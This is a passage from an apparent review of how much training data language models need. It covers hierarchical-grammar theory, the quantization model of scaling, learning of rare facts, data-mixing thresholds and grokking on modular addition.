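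In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, a separate group, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), found the same order of learning in a related grammar with 16-token sentences and unequal probabilities for the expansions. They made versions of the grammar without the longer-range correlations and calculated the best possible predictions for each. During training, a transformer's predictions matched the best short-range predictions first, then those using progressively longer ranges. The experiment tracked learning over training time on a fixed dataset, so it supports the order of learning but not the thresholds. With unequal probabilities, the correlations no longer fall in steps, and the group left calculating a threshold to future work. Sharp steps are probably a product of the toy grammar's regularity. Cagnetta and Wyart themselves attribute them to its fixed tree shape and equal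 probabilities.

The formulas for the correlations and the noise are derived by calculation and become exact as v and m grow large. Cagnetta and Wyart have experimental evidence, but no proof, that gradient descent learns each level at its threshold. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) report in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that Ren and colleagues have since proved the corresponding result for supervised learning, in which every training sentence has a label. That proof does not cover next-token prediction.

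### Predicting the slope of a learning curve

English has no fixed tree and no visible steps, but the data threshold can still grow with distance. To turn a horizon into a loss, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues needed to know how much each additional token of context helps. They assume that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous k tokens, approaches its floor as k^(−γ). A model with horizon k is left with about that much excess loss. Since the horizon grows as D^(1/(2β)), the excess loss falls as

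D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent, which earlier work could only fit to finished training runs, is then a ratio of two properties of the text.

The team measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated β by counting token pairs. Counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with their length, so they estimated it from the losses of transformers trained on the largest datasets. Mamba (a different kind of neural network) and a very large lookup table gave matching results. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it depends on γ, which comes from trained models.

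Most of the models tested had about 98 million parameters. The test also included larger models, up to 600 million parameters on WikiText, to make sure that the models were not too small to reach a lower loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, the gain from longer context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, the decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
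| Exponent fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Exponent fitted to the most points | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The WikiText prediction is correct but imprecise. Its β comes from six distances up to 32 tokens, and its central value of γ comes from only three points. TinyStories provides a more precise test. The prediction fits the smaller TinyStories datasets well, but the measured slope becomes shallower as larger datasets are included. With 12 points, the measured range barely overlaps the predicted range. The team expects the formula to fail once the horizon approaches the context window's length, which may explain the weaker agreement.

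The derivation applies to the loss minus its floor, but the team fitted power laws to the total loss. This works while the loss is far above the floor. It also makes the fitted exponents more comparable to those of the 2020 scaling law, which has no floor, than to those of the 2022 law.

A more demanding test compares the loss curves for different context lengths k. A model's loss given four previous tokens starts to level off at a much smaller dataset than its loss given 64. If the theory is right, dividing the dataset size by k^(2β) and multiplying the loss by k^γ should place all these curves on top of one another. The curves line up for the GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and the match visibly worsens when β is set outside its measured range. This would be hard to explain if data thresholds did not grow with distance in roughly the predicted way.

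LLaMA-style transformers are an exception. On TinyStories, their curves line up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The overall slope of their learning curve still matches the predicted 0.185, but putting 0.65 into the formula would give 0.25. The two tests therefore disagree for this architecture, and the paper leaves the reason open.

The formula also assumes that the horizon limits how fast the loss falls. More data can lower the loss by extending the horizon or by improving predictions from the tokens already within it, and the slower process determines the slope. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the researchers found that predictions within the horizon improved faster than the overall loss, as the formula requires. They expect tables of counts and shallow networks to fail this condition.

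### What a longer horizon costs

Doubling the horizon requires multiplying the dataset size by 2^(2β). The table includes an earlier test by Cagnetta and Wyart, who trained small transformers on individual characters from Shakespeare and Wikipedia. The loss stopped improving at a dataset size that grew with the context window, as predicted from the correlations.

| Text and tokens | 2β | Data needed for twice the horizon | Data needed for ten times the horizon |
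|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, word pieces | 1.76 | 3.4 times | 58 times |
| WikiText, word pieces | 1.88 | 3.7 times | 76 times |
| Shakespeare, characters | about 2.8 | 7 times | 630 times |
| Wikipedia, characters | about 3.1 | 9 times | 1,300 times |

Because of the uncertainty in β, doubling the horizon for WikiText could take anywhere from 2.9 to 4.6 times the data. The two Wikipedia rows have different exponents even though they use the same articles, so the exponent depends heavily on the choice of tokens and how correlations are measured. These multipliers therefore can't be assumed to hold for proteins or sensor readings without new measurements. The exponents also describe only how the horizon grows. Its starting length depends on how strong the correlations are, so a small dataset with strong long-range structure could support a longer horizon than a much larger one with weak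 structure.

A longer horizon reduces the excess loss only modestly. On TinyStories, 3.4 times the data doubles the horizon and cuts the excess loss by about 20%. On WikiText, 3.7 times the data cuts it by about 17%. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times the data on TinyStories and 140 times on WikiText.

The largest datasets in these experiments gave horizons of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, which is enough for syntax but far shorter than a chapter or a computer program. If the TinyStories exponent held at longer distances, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times the data. That estimate is unreliable because WikiText's correlations already change their rate of decay beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues do not know whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of more than 100,000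 tokens.

A model with a short horizon can still write fluently over short stretches, but it loses consistency across long ones. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with another tree-shaped language. In one version, the tokens are colours, each symbol in the tree must differ in colour from its parent, and a sequence is valid only if some such tree could have produced it. When the tree has enough branches for the number of colours, a model that sees only a small part of the sequence will almost always generate an invalid one. Transformers trained on 4,096-token sequences behaved in line with this result. The paper compares the failure to code in which each function compiles but the program does not. The experiments shortened the context window and did not vary the dataset size. But if a small dataset acts like a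 short context window, as Cagnetta and Wyart propose, a transformer trained on too little data should fail in a similar way.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Thresholds depend on the model as well as the language. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks on the Random Hierarchy Model and derived a different formula for each.

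Their letter l has a new meaning. In the 2024 formula, l is the height of the ancestor that the last token shares with the furthest token in use. In the 2025 paper, l is the level of the highest hidden symbols that the network has worked out. To work out symbols at one level, the network has to detect correlations that pass through an ancestor one level higher, so v × m^(2l−1) becomes v × m^(2l+1). The thresholds themselves stay the same. For convolutional networks, the formula is v × m^(l+2). With v = 32 and m = 8, and leaving out the correction of one third:

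| Hidden level, l | Transformer, v × m^(2l+1) | Convolutional network, v × m^(l+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 131,072 |
| 3 | 67,108,864 | 1,048,576 |

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, which matches the grammar's use of the same expansion rules throughout. Once the network has learned from nearby tokens which pairs are synonyms, it can recognise them anywhere in the sentence. It can then compare the last token with hidden symbols, which correlate with that token more strongly than the raw tokens beneath them do. A transformer has no built-in assumption that the rules are the same at every position, so it has to learn the synonyms at distant positions from weaker evidence.

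The experiments matched both formulas. With v = 16 and m = 4, the transformer's excess loss fell as one over the square root of the number of examples, and the convolutional network's fell as one over the number itself. Halving the excess loss therefore took four times the data for the transformer and twice the data for the convolutional network. Transformers trained with either of two optimisers improved at the same rate, so the optimiser did not cause the difference. A third network had the same small windows as the convolutional one but separate parameters at each position. It improved as fast as the convolutional network for the first two steps and then slowed to the transformer's rate, which suggests that the convolutional network's advantage comes from using the same filter at every position.

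This comparison favored the convolutional network, because its layers matched the levels of the tree and its filters were exactly as wide as one expansion. Real sentences have trees of many shapes, and the researchers suggest that attention may handle those better.

The training task was also unusual because the networks predicted only the last token of each sentence. Korchinski and colleagues instead trained a transformer to fill in tokens missing from random positions, and found that the number of examples it needed to learn a grammar with L levels grew as v × m^(L+1). This is the same as the formula for convolutional networks, since the highest level below the root is L − 1. The formulas probably match because every pair of tokens has a missing token near it in some examples, so short-range correlations can reveal the synonyms at every position. Ordinary language models also predict at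 every position, so the transformer's disadvantage in the 2025 experiments may not apply to them.

### Predicting internal representations

Even with the better formula, each extra level multiplies the required data by m, because the network always predicts a token at the bottom of the tree. The higher a symbol is in the tree, the more weakly it correlates with any single token. Korchinski and colleagues studied what happens when a network predicts its own internal representations instead.

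They analysed data2vec, an existing training method that uses two copies of a network. One copy, the teacher, reads the whole sequence. The other, the student, reads it with some tokens hidden and learns to predict the teacher's internal vectors at those positions. The teacher's parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's. At first the teacher's vectors contain little more than the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden symbols. The averaging passes these symbols on to the teacher, they become part of what the student has to predict, and the student can then work out the level above from symbols directly below it. Every level becomes about as hard as the lowest one. The number of examples needed therefore grows as

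v × m^3

however many levels there are. Suppose v is 32, m is 8 and the grammar has ten levels, so that a sentence has 1,024 tokens. The formula for predicting tokens gives about 275 billion examples, and the formula for predicting representations gives 16,384. These are growth rates with the constant factors left out, so neither is a forecast for an actual training run, but constants are unlikely to close a gap of that size.

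The proof is for a simpler procedure, a clustering algorithm that groups synonyms one level at a time. The proof assumes that allowed expansions occur about equally often, that different hidden symbols have distinguishable contexts, and that the clustering step tolerates small errors. Under those conditions, the data requirement depends only logarithmically on the number of levels. In experiments, the algorithm's data requirement grew as m to the power 3.1, give or take 0.3. For a stacked neural network built on the same principle, the power was 2.9, and increasing the number of levels from three to seven did not raise its data requirement.

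For data2vec itself, the researchers have an argument and experiments but no proof. The argument assumes that the teacher's vectors contain the hidden symbols in a simple form, which they checked numerically, and that gradient descent picks up any correlation larger than the noise. On a four-level grammar, the amount of data that data2vec needed grew as m^2.8, consistent with m^3. When the same transformer was trained to predict missing tokens, the amount it needed grew as m^5.

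All of these tests of data2vec used the toy grammar, with its fixed tree and unambiguous rules. Korchinski and colleagues propose training data2vec and a next-token model of the same architecture on larger and larger language datasets. They expect a wide gap between the two models on small datasets and almost none on very large ones.

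## How many occurrences a rare fact or pattern needs

Rarity, like distance, can make a pattern need a lot of data. A model trained only once on a clear sentence giving a minor poet's birthplace will probably not learn the fact. Learning a rare pattern depends on how often it occurs in the training data, and dataset size matters mainly because it determines that count.

### From occurrences to tokens

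Suppose a model learns a pattern after 100 occurrences, and the pattern appears once in every ten million tokens. The model then needs about 100 × 10,000,000 tokens, or one billion. A corpus of five million tokens would contain the pattern 0.5 times on average. If occurrences are independent, the pattern has a 39% chance of appearing at all and practically no chance of appearing 100 times.

| How often the pattern appears | Tokens needed for 100 occurrences | Expected occurrences in five million tokens |
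|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Once per 50,000 tokens | 5 million | 100 |
| Once per million tokens | 100 million | 5 |
| Once per ten million tokens | 1 billion | 0.5 |
| Once per billion tokens | 100 billion | 0.005 |

These are averages, and the actual count in the example varies by about 10 in either direction, so a billion tokens gives only about an even chance of reaching 100 occurrences. With 1.2 billion tokens, the chance is about 97%. Occurrences in real text also cluster. For example, one document may name an obscure person twenty times while no other document mentions them.

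How often a pattern appears depends on the source of the text as well as on the pattern. A drug name that appears once per ten million tokens on the web might appear once per 5,000 tokens in cardiology notes. Five million tokens of notes would then contain it 1,000 times, as often as ten billion tokens of web text. A small specialised dataset can therefore be large enough for a model to learn the patterns of its own field.

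### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built an explanation of scaling laws on this kind of count. They assume that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as adding two numbers. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The third assumption is that the frequencies follow a power law. If j is a skill's rank, with the most frequently needed skill at rank 1, the probability that a random prediction needs it is

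p(j) ∝ j^−(1+α)

Word frequencies follow a similar rule, Zipf's law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the assumptions under which neural scaling laws follow from Zipf's law.

Suppose that a network needs τ occurrences to learn any one skill. In D tokens, the skill of rank j comes up about D × p(j) times. The last skill the network learns, at rank J, is the one that comes up exactly τ times, so D × p(J) = τ. Solving for J gives the number of skills learned:

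J ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

The excess loss comes from the skills beyond rank J. If each missing skill adds the same loss whenever a prediction needs it, the excess is proportional to the combined frequency of all the missing skills, which is proportional to J^(−α). Substituting for J gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

When the network's size is the limit instead, and every skill takes up the same number of parameters, J is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). The α in the frequency law is therefore the parameter exponent, which researchers can measure. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models each trained on about 300 billion tokens. With that value, a network learns 8.4 times as many skills from ten times the data, but its excess loss falls by only 16% because few predictions need the new skills.

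The loss on any one skill drops abruptly when its count reaches τ. The average loss over all skills falls smoothly because the drops come at different dataset sizes and each changes the average very little. With α at 0.083, a network that has already learned 1,000 skills lowers its excess loss by less than 0.01% when it learns one more, so a developer who watches only the average would not notice.

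### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each example is a string of bits. The first part identifies the subtask, which determines three bits in the second part. The answer is whether the number of ones among those three bits is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The researchers trained small networks, which were not transformers, on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The networks learned each subtask only when the dataset was larger than roughly a certain size. As the dataset grew, the average loss fell approximately as a power law, and the number of subtasks learned grew at about the predicted rate. For small values of α, the loss fell faster than predicted, possibly because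 the researchers stopped training before the network had learned every subtask it could.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, but more often it fell gradually. This could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or equally that learning is gradual and there are no separate skills. The researchers say the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each one would change the parameters of a small Pythia model. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicts 1.08, and the difference is within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

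Published scaling laws offer another test, because the model predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

| Scaling law | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

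In 2023, Michaud and colleagues could cite the second row as mild support, though they judged the published exponents too messy to settle the matter. The refit removes that support because its data exponent is larger than its parameter exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also found that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal. In single-pass training, the number of tokens grows with the number of steps, so the refit's nearly equal exponents fit the Domino model better.

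In the quantization model, a network stops learning new skills when it runs out of either parameters or occurrences, so additional data should help a large network more than a small one. The 2022 formula adds separate terms for size and data, so the predicted benefit is the same for large and small networks. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, making many passes over the same text. As the quantization model predicts, having less data hurt larger models more. Their SoftQ formula, which smooths out the quantization model's limits, fitted the results much better than the 2022 formula and also better than the original quantization formula. This supports the idea that size and data jointly limit learning, but not the claim that skills are discrete.

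### Rare facts in web text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of tens of thousands of quiz questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document is one that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, with no visible threshold. The quantization model would explain the gradual rise as an average over facts with different thresholds, but the data do not show whether individual facts have thresholds.

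Questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder, so the researchers made two further checks. People who could read the background text did best on these questions, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained two 4.8-billion-parameter models, one on a full web corpus and one on the same corpus without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that originally had many of them. It hardly changed accuracy on questions that had few, because the model trained on the full corpus already did poorly on those.

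Collecting more web text would improve accuracy on rare facts only slightly. At ten points per tenfold increase, a corpus five times larger would add about seven points. A fact that is rare in one corpus is also usually rare in others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement with size was so slow that the researchers estimated a model would need 10¹⁵ parameters, or 10¹⁸ by another estimate, to match people or a strong specialised system. Even the lower estimate is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they tested. Giving the model a relevant paragraph along with the question was a far more efficient way to raise accuracy, especially on rare facts.

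Accuracy still depends on frequency in recent models. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on new Korean words. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each logarithmic unit of mentions in a reference corpus, controlling for the word's age. On words taken from expert reports, GPT-5.6 scored 71% for words first recorded in 2020 and 41% for words first recorded in 2024.

All of these counts are approximate. Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some of it, so their counts are too high. Searching for an exact sentence gives counts that are too low, because a copy with one different quotation mark doesn't match (*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, 2026).

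### Invented facts with known counts

Researchers can avoid the counting problem by inventing the facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted fictional facts into the training text of 360-million-parameter models and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that learning looked slower in Kandpal's data because many of the counted documents did not state the fact. For that to be the whole explanation, the overcount would have to be worse for famous people and places, which is plausible because they appear together for many reasons. If only a third of the documents stated the fact at every frequency, the curve would shift sideways but would be no shallower.

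Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store depending on how often each fact appears in training. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each person's facts contain about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. An exposure is one appearance of a person's facts, usually in new wording, so 1,000 exposures need not mean 1,000 passes over the same text. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

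Parameters and exposures can therefore partly replace each other, so a larger model can learn a fact from fewer exposures. The facts about a million of these people, including their names, amount to about 55 million bits. At 1,000 exposures, a model with about 30 million parameters can learn nearly all of this information. At 100 exposures, a model about twice that size should be able to.

Varied wording also helps a model use a fact. Models that read one fixed biography per person 1,000 times stored nearly as many bits as models that read varied wordings, but they could hardly use the facts to answer questions phrased differently. Counting identical copies can therefore overstate what a model has learned.

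Learning a simple grammatical rule takes the same order of magnitude of occurrences. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) trained BabyBERTa, a small transformer, on sentences that followed artificial rules. The model needed a few hundred to a few thousand example sentences to learn a rule, and more for a more complex rule. If such a rule applies in one sentence out of ten, a few tens of thousands of sentences would be enough, and many small datasets are that large. A fact about one person may appear in only one sentence out of a million, so it would take far more text to supply as many examples.

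### When other text crowds facts out

In those experiments, most of the text was worth learning. To test what happens when most of it isn't, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with other biographies and compared how much the models stored about the people in the remaining eighth.

| Other seven-eighths of the tokens | Exposures per useful fact | Storage of useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no other text |
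|---|---|---|
| 100 million random people | 100 | One-twentieth |
| 100 million random people | 300 | One-third |
| 100 million random people | 1,000 | About three-quarters |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million random people, with a marker on each useful biography | 100 | Half |
| 100 million random people, with a marker on each useful biography | 300 | Unchanged |

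In the first row, the useful facts appeared 100 times, just as they had without the other text, but the models learned almost none of them. The harm came from the many new details in the other text, which the models couldn't usefully learn. Large amounts of repetitive text did no harm, so dilution alone was not the cause. Adding a marker to the start of each useful biography, similar to a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the harm.

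Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into real educational web pages and found sharp thresholds in the share of biographies needed for models to learn them. With 320,000 people, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens could answer almost no questions about the biographies when these made up 10% to 25% of the tokens. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million people and models with 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%.

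Gu and colleagues tested whether the smaller model had seen each biography too few times. They kept the share of biographies at 20% and trained the model on 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. The model also had enough capacity to store the biographies. If each one carried 47.6 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, all 320,000 would total about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 19 million parameters outside the model's token tables could alone hold 38 million bits.

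The explanation that Gu and colleagues offer is competition for capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a model does best to spend each bit of capacity where it reduces that average most. A bit spent on a fact saves loss only when the fact comes up, so its value is proportional to the fact's frequency, f. A bit spent on web text has a value that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful web patterns. If the loss on web text falls as N^(−α), the value of one more bit falls as N^−(1+α). A fact is worth learning only if its frequency exceeds

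f ∝ N^−(1+α)

The quantization model gives the same formula when the parameter count N limits learning: the network learns skills up to a rank proportional to N, and the frequency at that rank is proportional to N^−(1+α). To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with 10,000 biographies, which varied widely in frequency and made up 1% of the tokens. The minimum frequency needed to learn a biography fell as N^−1.15, while the formula predicted N^−1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The pattern also appeared in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

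Because of this competition, a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the training data. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies and let the rest appear twice as often, accuracy rose to 37%, but when they kept 62.5%, it was near zero. For real Wikipedia biographies, they added compact versions that gave only the name, birth date and occupation, which raised the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

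The biographies are unusually uniform, so they all cross the threshold together. Gu and colleagues expect a mixed source such as Wikipedia to show a less abrupt change, because its facts differ in frequency and difficulty.

### Absolute count or share of the data

In contrast to the results above, the absolute number of occurrences matters more for some patterns than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a near-constant number of documents can teach a model a specific association, regardless of the corpus's size.

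The two findings may be compatible, because Gu and colleagues lengthened training without changing the model's size, whereas developers usually enlarge the model along with the corpus. If both grow tenfold, a pattern with a fixed number of occurrences becomes ten times rarer, but Gu's exponent implies that the larger model can learn patterns 14 times rarer. The required number of occurrences would then fall by about 30%, which is close to constant. If only the corpus grew, the required number would rise tenfold once the model's capacity was the limit. This is only a possible explanation, because it applies an exponent measured on biographies to other kinds of association, and a single association takes up very little capacity while hundreds of thousands of biographies take up a lot.

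When developers mix a small specialised dataset into a larger corpus, the number of times a fact occurs stays the same, but its share of the training data falls. A fact that occurs 100 times in five million tokens appears once per 50,000 tokens. After mixing with 100 billion tokens of web text, it appears about once per billion. Gu's 70-million-parameter model failed to learn the biographies after 3,000 exposures, even though they were about six times more frequent than that.

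## The dataset size at which memorising gives way to generalising

A model has to learn facts about individual people separately, because it can't infer a fact about one person from a fact about another. But if it learns a rule from some cases, it can apply that rule to all the others. Researchers can see most clearly how many cases this takes in small arithmetic tasks, where they can list every possible question and check every answer. A transformer trained on too few examples memorises them and learns little else. If it has somewhat more, it finds the rule, sometimes long after it has memorised every example.

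### Grokking on addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The number 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and researchers train a transformer on some of them and test it on the rest. Each number is a token with no built-in order, so the model has to learn from the training pairs that 57 comes after 56. Random guessing is right less than 1% of the time.

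In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), Zhu, Fu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on different numbers of pairs.

| Training pairs | Share of all pairs | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | About 100% within 500 steps | Below 50% |
| 1,500 | 12% | About 100% within 500 steps | Below 50% |
| 2,000 | 16% | About 100% within 500 steps | About 100% after 3,500 steps |
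| Largest sets, up to 9,576 | Up to 75% | About 100% within 500 steps | About 100% after 500 steps |

Researchers call the late generalisation in the third row grokking. It is surprising because a model that makes no errors on its training set seems to have nothing left to learn. Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023 and found that it places the numbers around circles and adds them by adding their angles. This mechanism develops gradually and keeps strengthening long after the model has fitted the training set.

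The critical dataset size is the size at which a model starts to generalise instead of only memorising. Estimates differ even for this one task. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, put it somewhat below 1,500 pairs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that models needed 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for near-perfect accuracy, depending on model size. Some of this variation may come from how long the researchers trained their models. The time to generalise rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and some of Varma's runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes over the data before generalising fully. A model that fails on 1,500 pairs in a short run might therefore succeed in a much longer one.

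### Why a critical size exists

Varma and colleagues explain the threshold by how large the parameters must be for each solution. A network can lower its training loss by giving the right answers more confidently, usually by making its parameters larger. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, limits this growth. If two mechanisms both give the right answers, training under weight decay favours the one that reaches a given confidence with smaller parameters.

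On modular addition, one mechanism stores the answer to each training pair and another computes the sum. The storing mechanism needs more weight for every additional pair, but the computing mechanism doesn't, because it already gets the new pair right. Storage therefore needs less weight than the rule for a handful of pairs and more for thousands, and the critical dataset size is the point where the two need the same amount. Above that size, the network first memorises, because storage is quicker to learn, and then weight decay gradually moves weight from the stored answers to the rule. Below it, weight decay doesn't favour switching to the rule.

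Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a network's parameters must be to memorise and to generalise. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the circle mechanism. For a fixed level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not.

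The account also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, even though every pair in the subset followed the rule. The drop was sharp and came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the account predicts. The researchers call this loss ungrokking and reproduced it on several other tasks.

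Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of memorising and generalising mechanisms. In 200 training runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't strictly imply it, so the result is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is.

Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues accept as the main gap in their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker tendency towards small parameters. Later evidence on parameter size conflicts. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the total size of the parameters in 14 runs with a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation. It shrank during the delay in every run, typically to 42% of its earlier value. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi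 (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw the total size grow while the network generalised, and concluded that neither weight decay nor shrinking parameters are essential. But their successful runs without weight decay used an already trained network as a teacher. Without the teacher, the same networks failed to generalise in the time allowed unless they had weight decay. Varma and colleagues' explanation therefore still looks like a good description of training from scratch.

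Dataset size is also decisive in theories that follow the training process in detail. Early in training, a network's internal features hardly change, so it predicts the answer for a new pair by comparing it with the training pairs, using a measure of similarity fixed before it saw any data. Since the numbers are arbitrary tokens, this measure contains no information about which pairs have the same answer. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method of this kind needs a constant fraction of all the pairs, however large the addition table. Once the features start to change, a two-layer network with suitably bounded parameters can generalise from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For p = 113, this is about 2,600 pairs, or 21% of the table. For p = 1,009, it is about 101,000 pairs, or 10%, so the necessary share falls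 as the table grows.

In the same experiments, starting with smaller parameters removed the delay between memorising and generalising. The delay is therefore separate from the dataset-size threshold, and a model can have too little data without ever showing a sudden late improvement.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses two-layer networks on a wider class of arithmetic tasks. The output layer first fits the training set using random internal features. Each internal unit then shifts towards a feature that best predicts the training answers. These features also work on new pairs if there are enough examples, but with too few, the best predictors reflect chance regularities in the sample and work only on the training set.

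### From addition to film and restaurant reviews

Addition has an exact rule and no noise. To see whether the same happens with real text, Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to distinguish positive from negative reviews, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used film reviews from IMDB and reviews of restaurants and other businesses from Yelp. To produce a delay, they multiplied the starting parameters by ten and used much weaker weight decay than in the addition experiment.

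Under these conditions, a model trained on IMDB reviews memorised them, but its accuracy on the test reviews stayed at about 50% until about 350,000 steps, when it jumped to about 87%. But accuracy rose gradually with dataset size, from about 67% with small subsets of the roughly 21,000 training reviews to about 80% with larger ones. On Yelp, cutting the training set from about 352,000 reviews to a tenth of that lowered performance by only about 5%.

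The model learned something even from the small IMDB subsets, probably because single words such as "awful" say a lot about a review. Classifying reviews has no equivalent of the all-or-nothing step from storing sums to computing them. The critical size on reviews also means something different from the one in Varma's account, because Zhu and colleagues define it as the smallest number of examples that gives a chosen test accuracy. The choice of accuracy matters little on addition, where the curve is so steep, but on reviews every choice gives a different critical size, and none of them marks a change in what the model is doing.

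Varma and colleagues expected this limit. In their explanation, a sharp change occurs only when a model can memorise in a way that is quick to learn but inefficient, or generalise in a way that is slower to learn but efficient, with no intermediate methods. Language draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, each of which can differ in how quickly it is learned and how efficient it is. This resembles the quantization model, in which many separate thresholds add up to a smooth curve. A critical dataset size may exist for a particular rule in real data, but there is little reason to expect a single one for a whole dataset.

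### Whether larger models need more examples

Zhu and colleagues found that the critical dataset size increases with model size, while Huang and colleagues found that it decreases, though their experiments had little in common.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying film reviews | Addition modulo 113 |
| Exact rule available | No | Yes |
| Hidden size (length of the internal vectors) | 16 to 256 | 32 to 64 |
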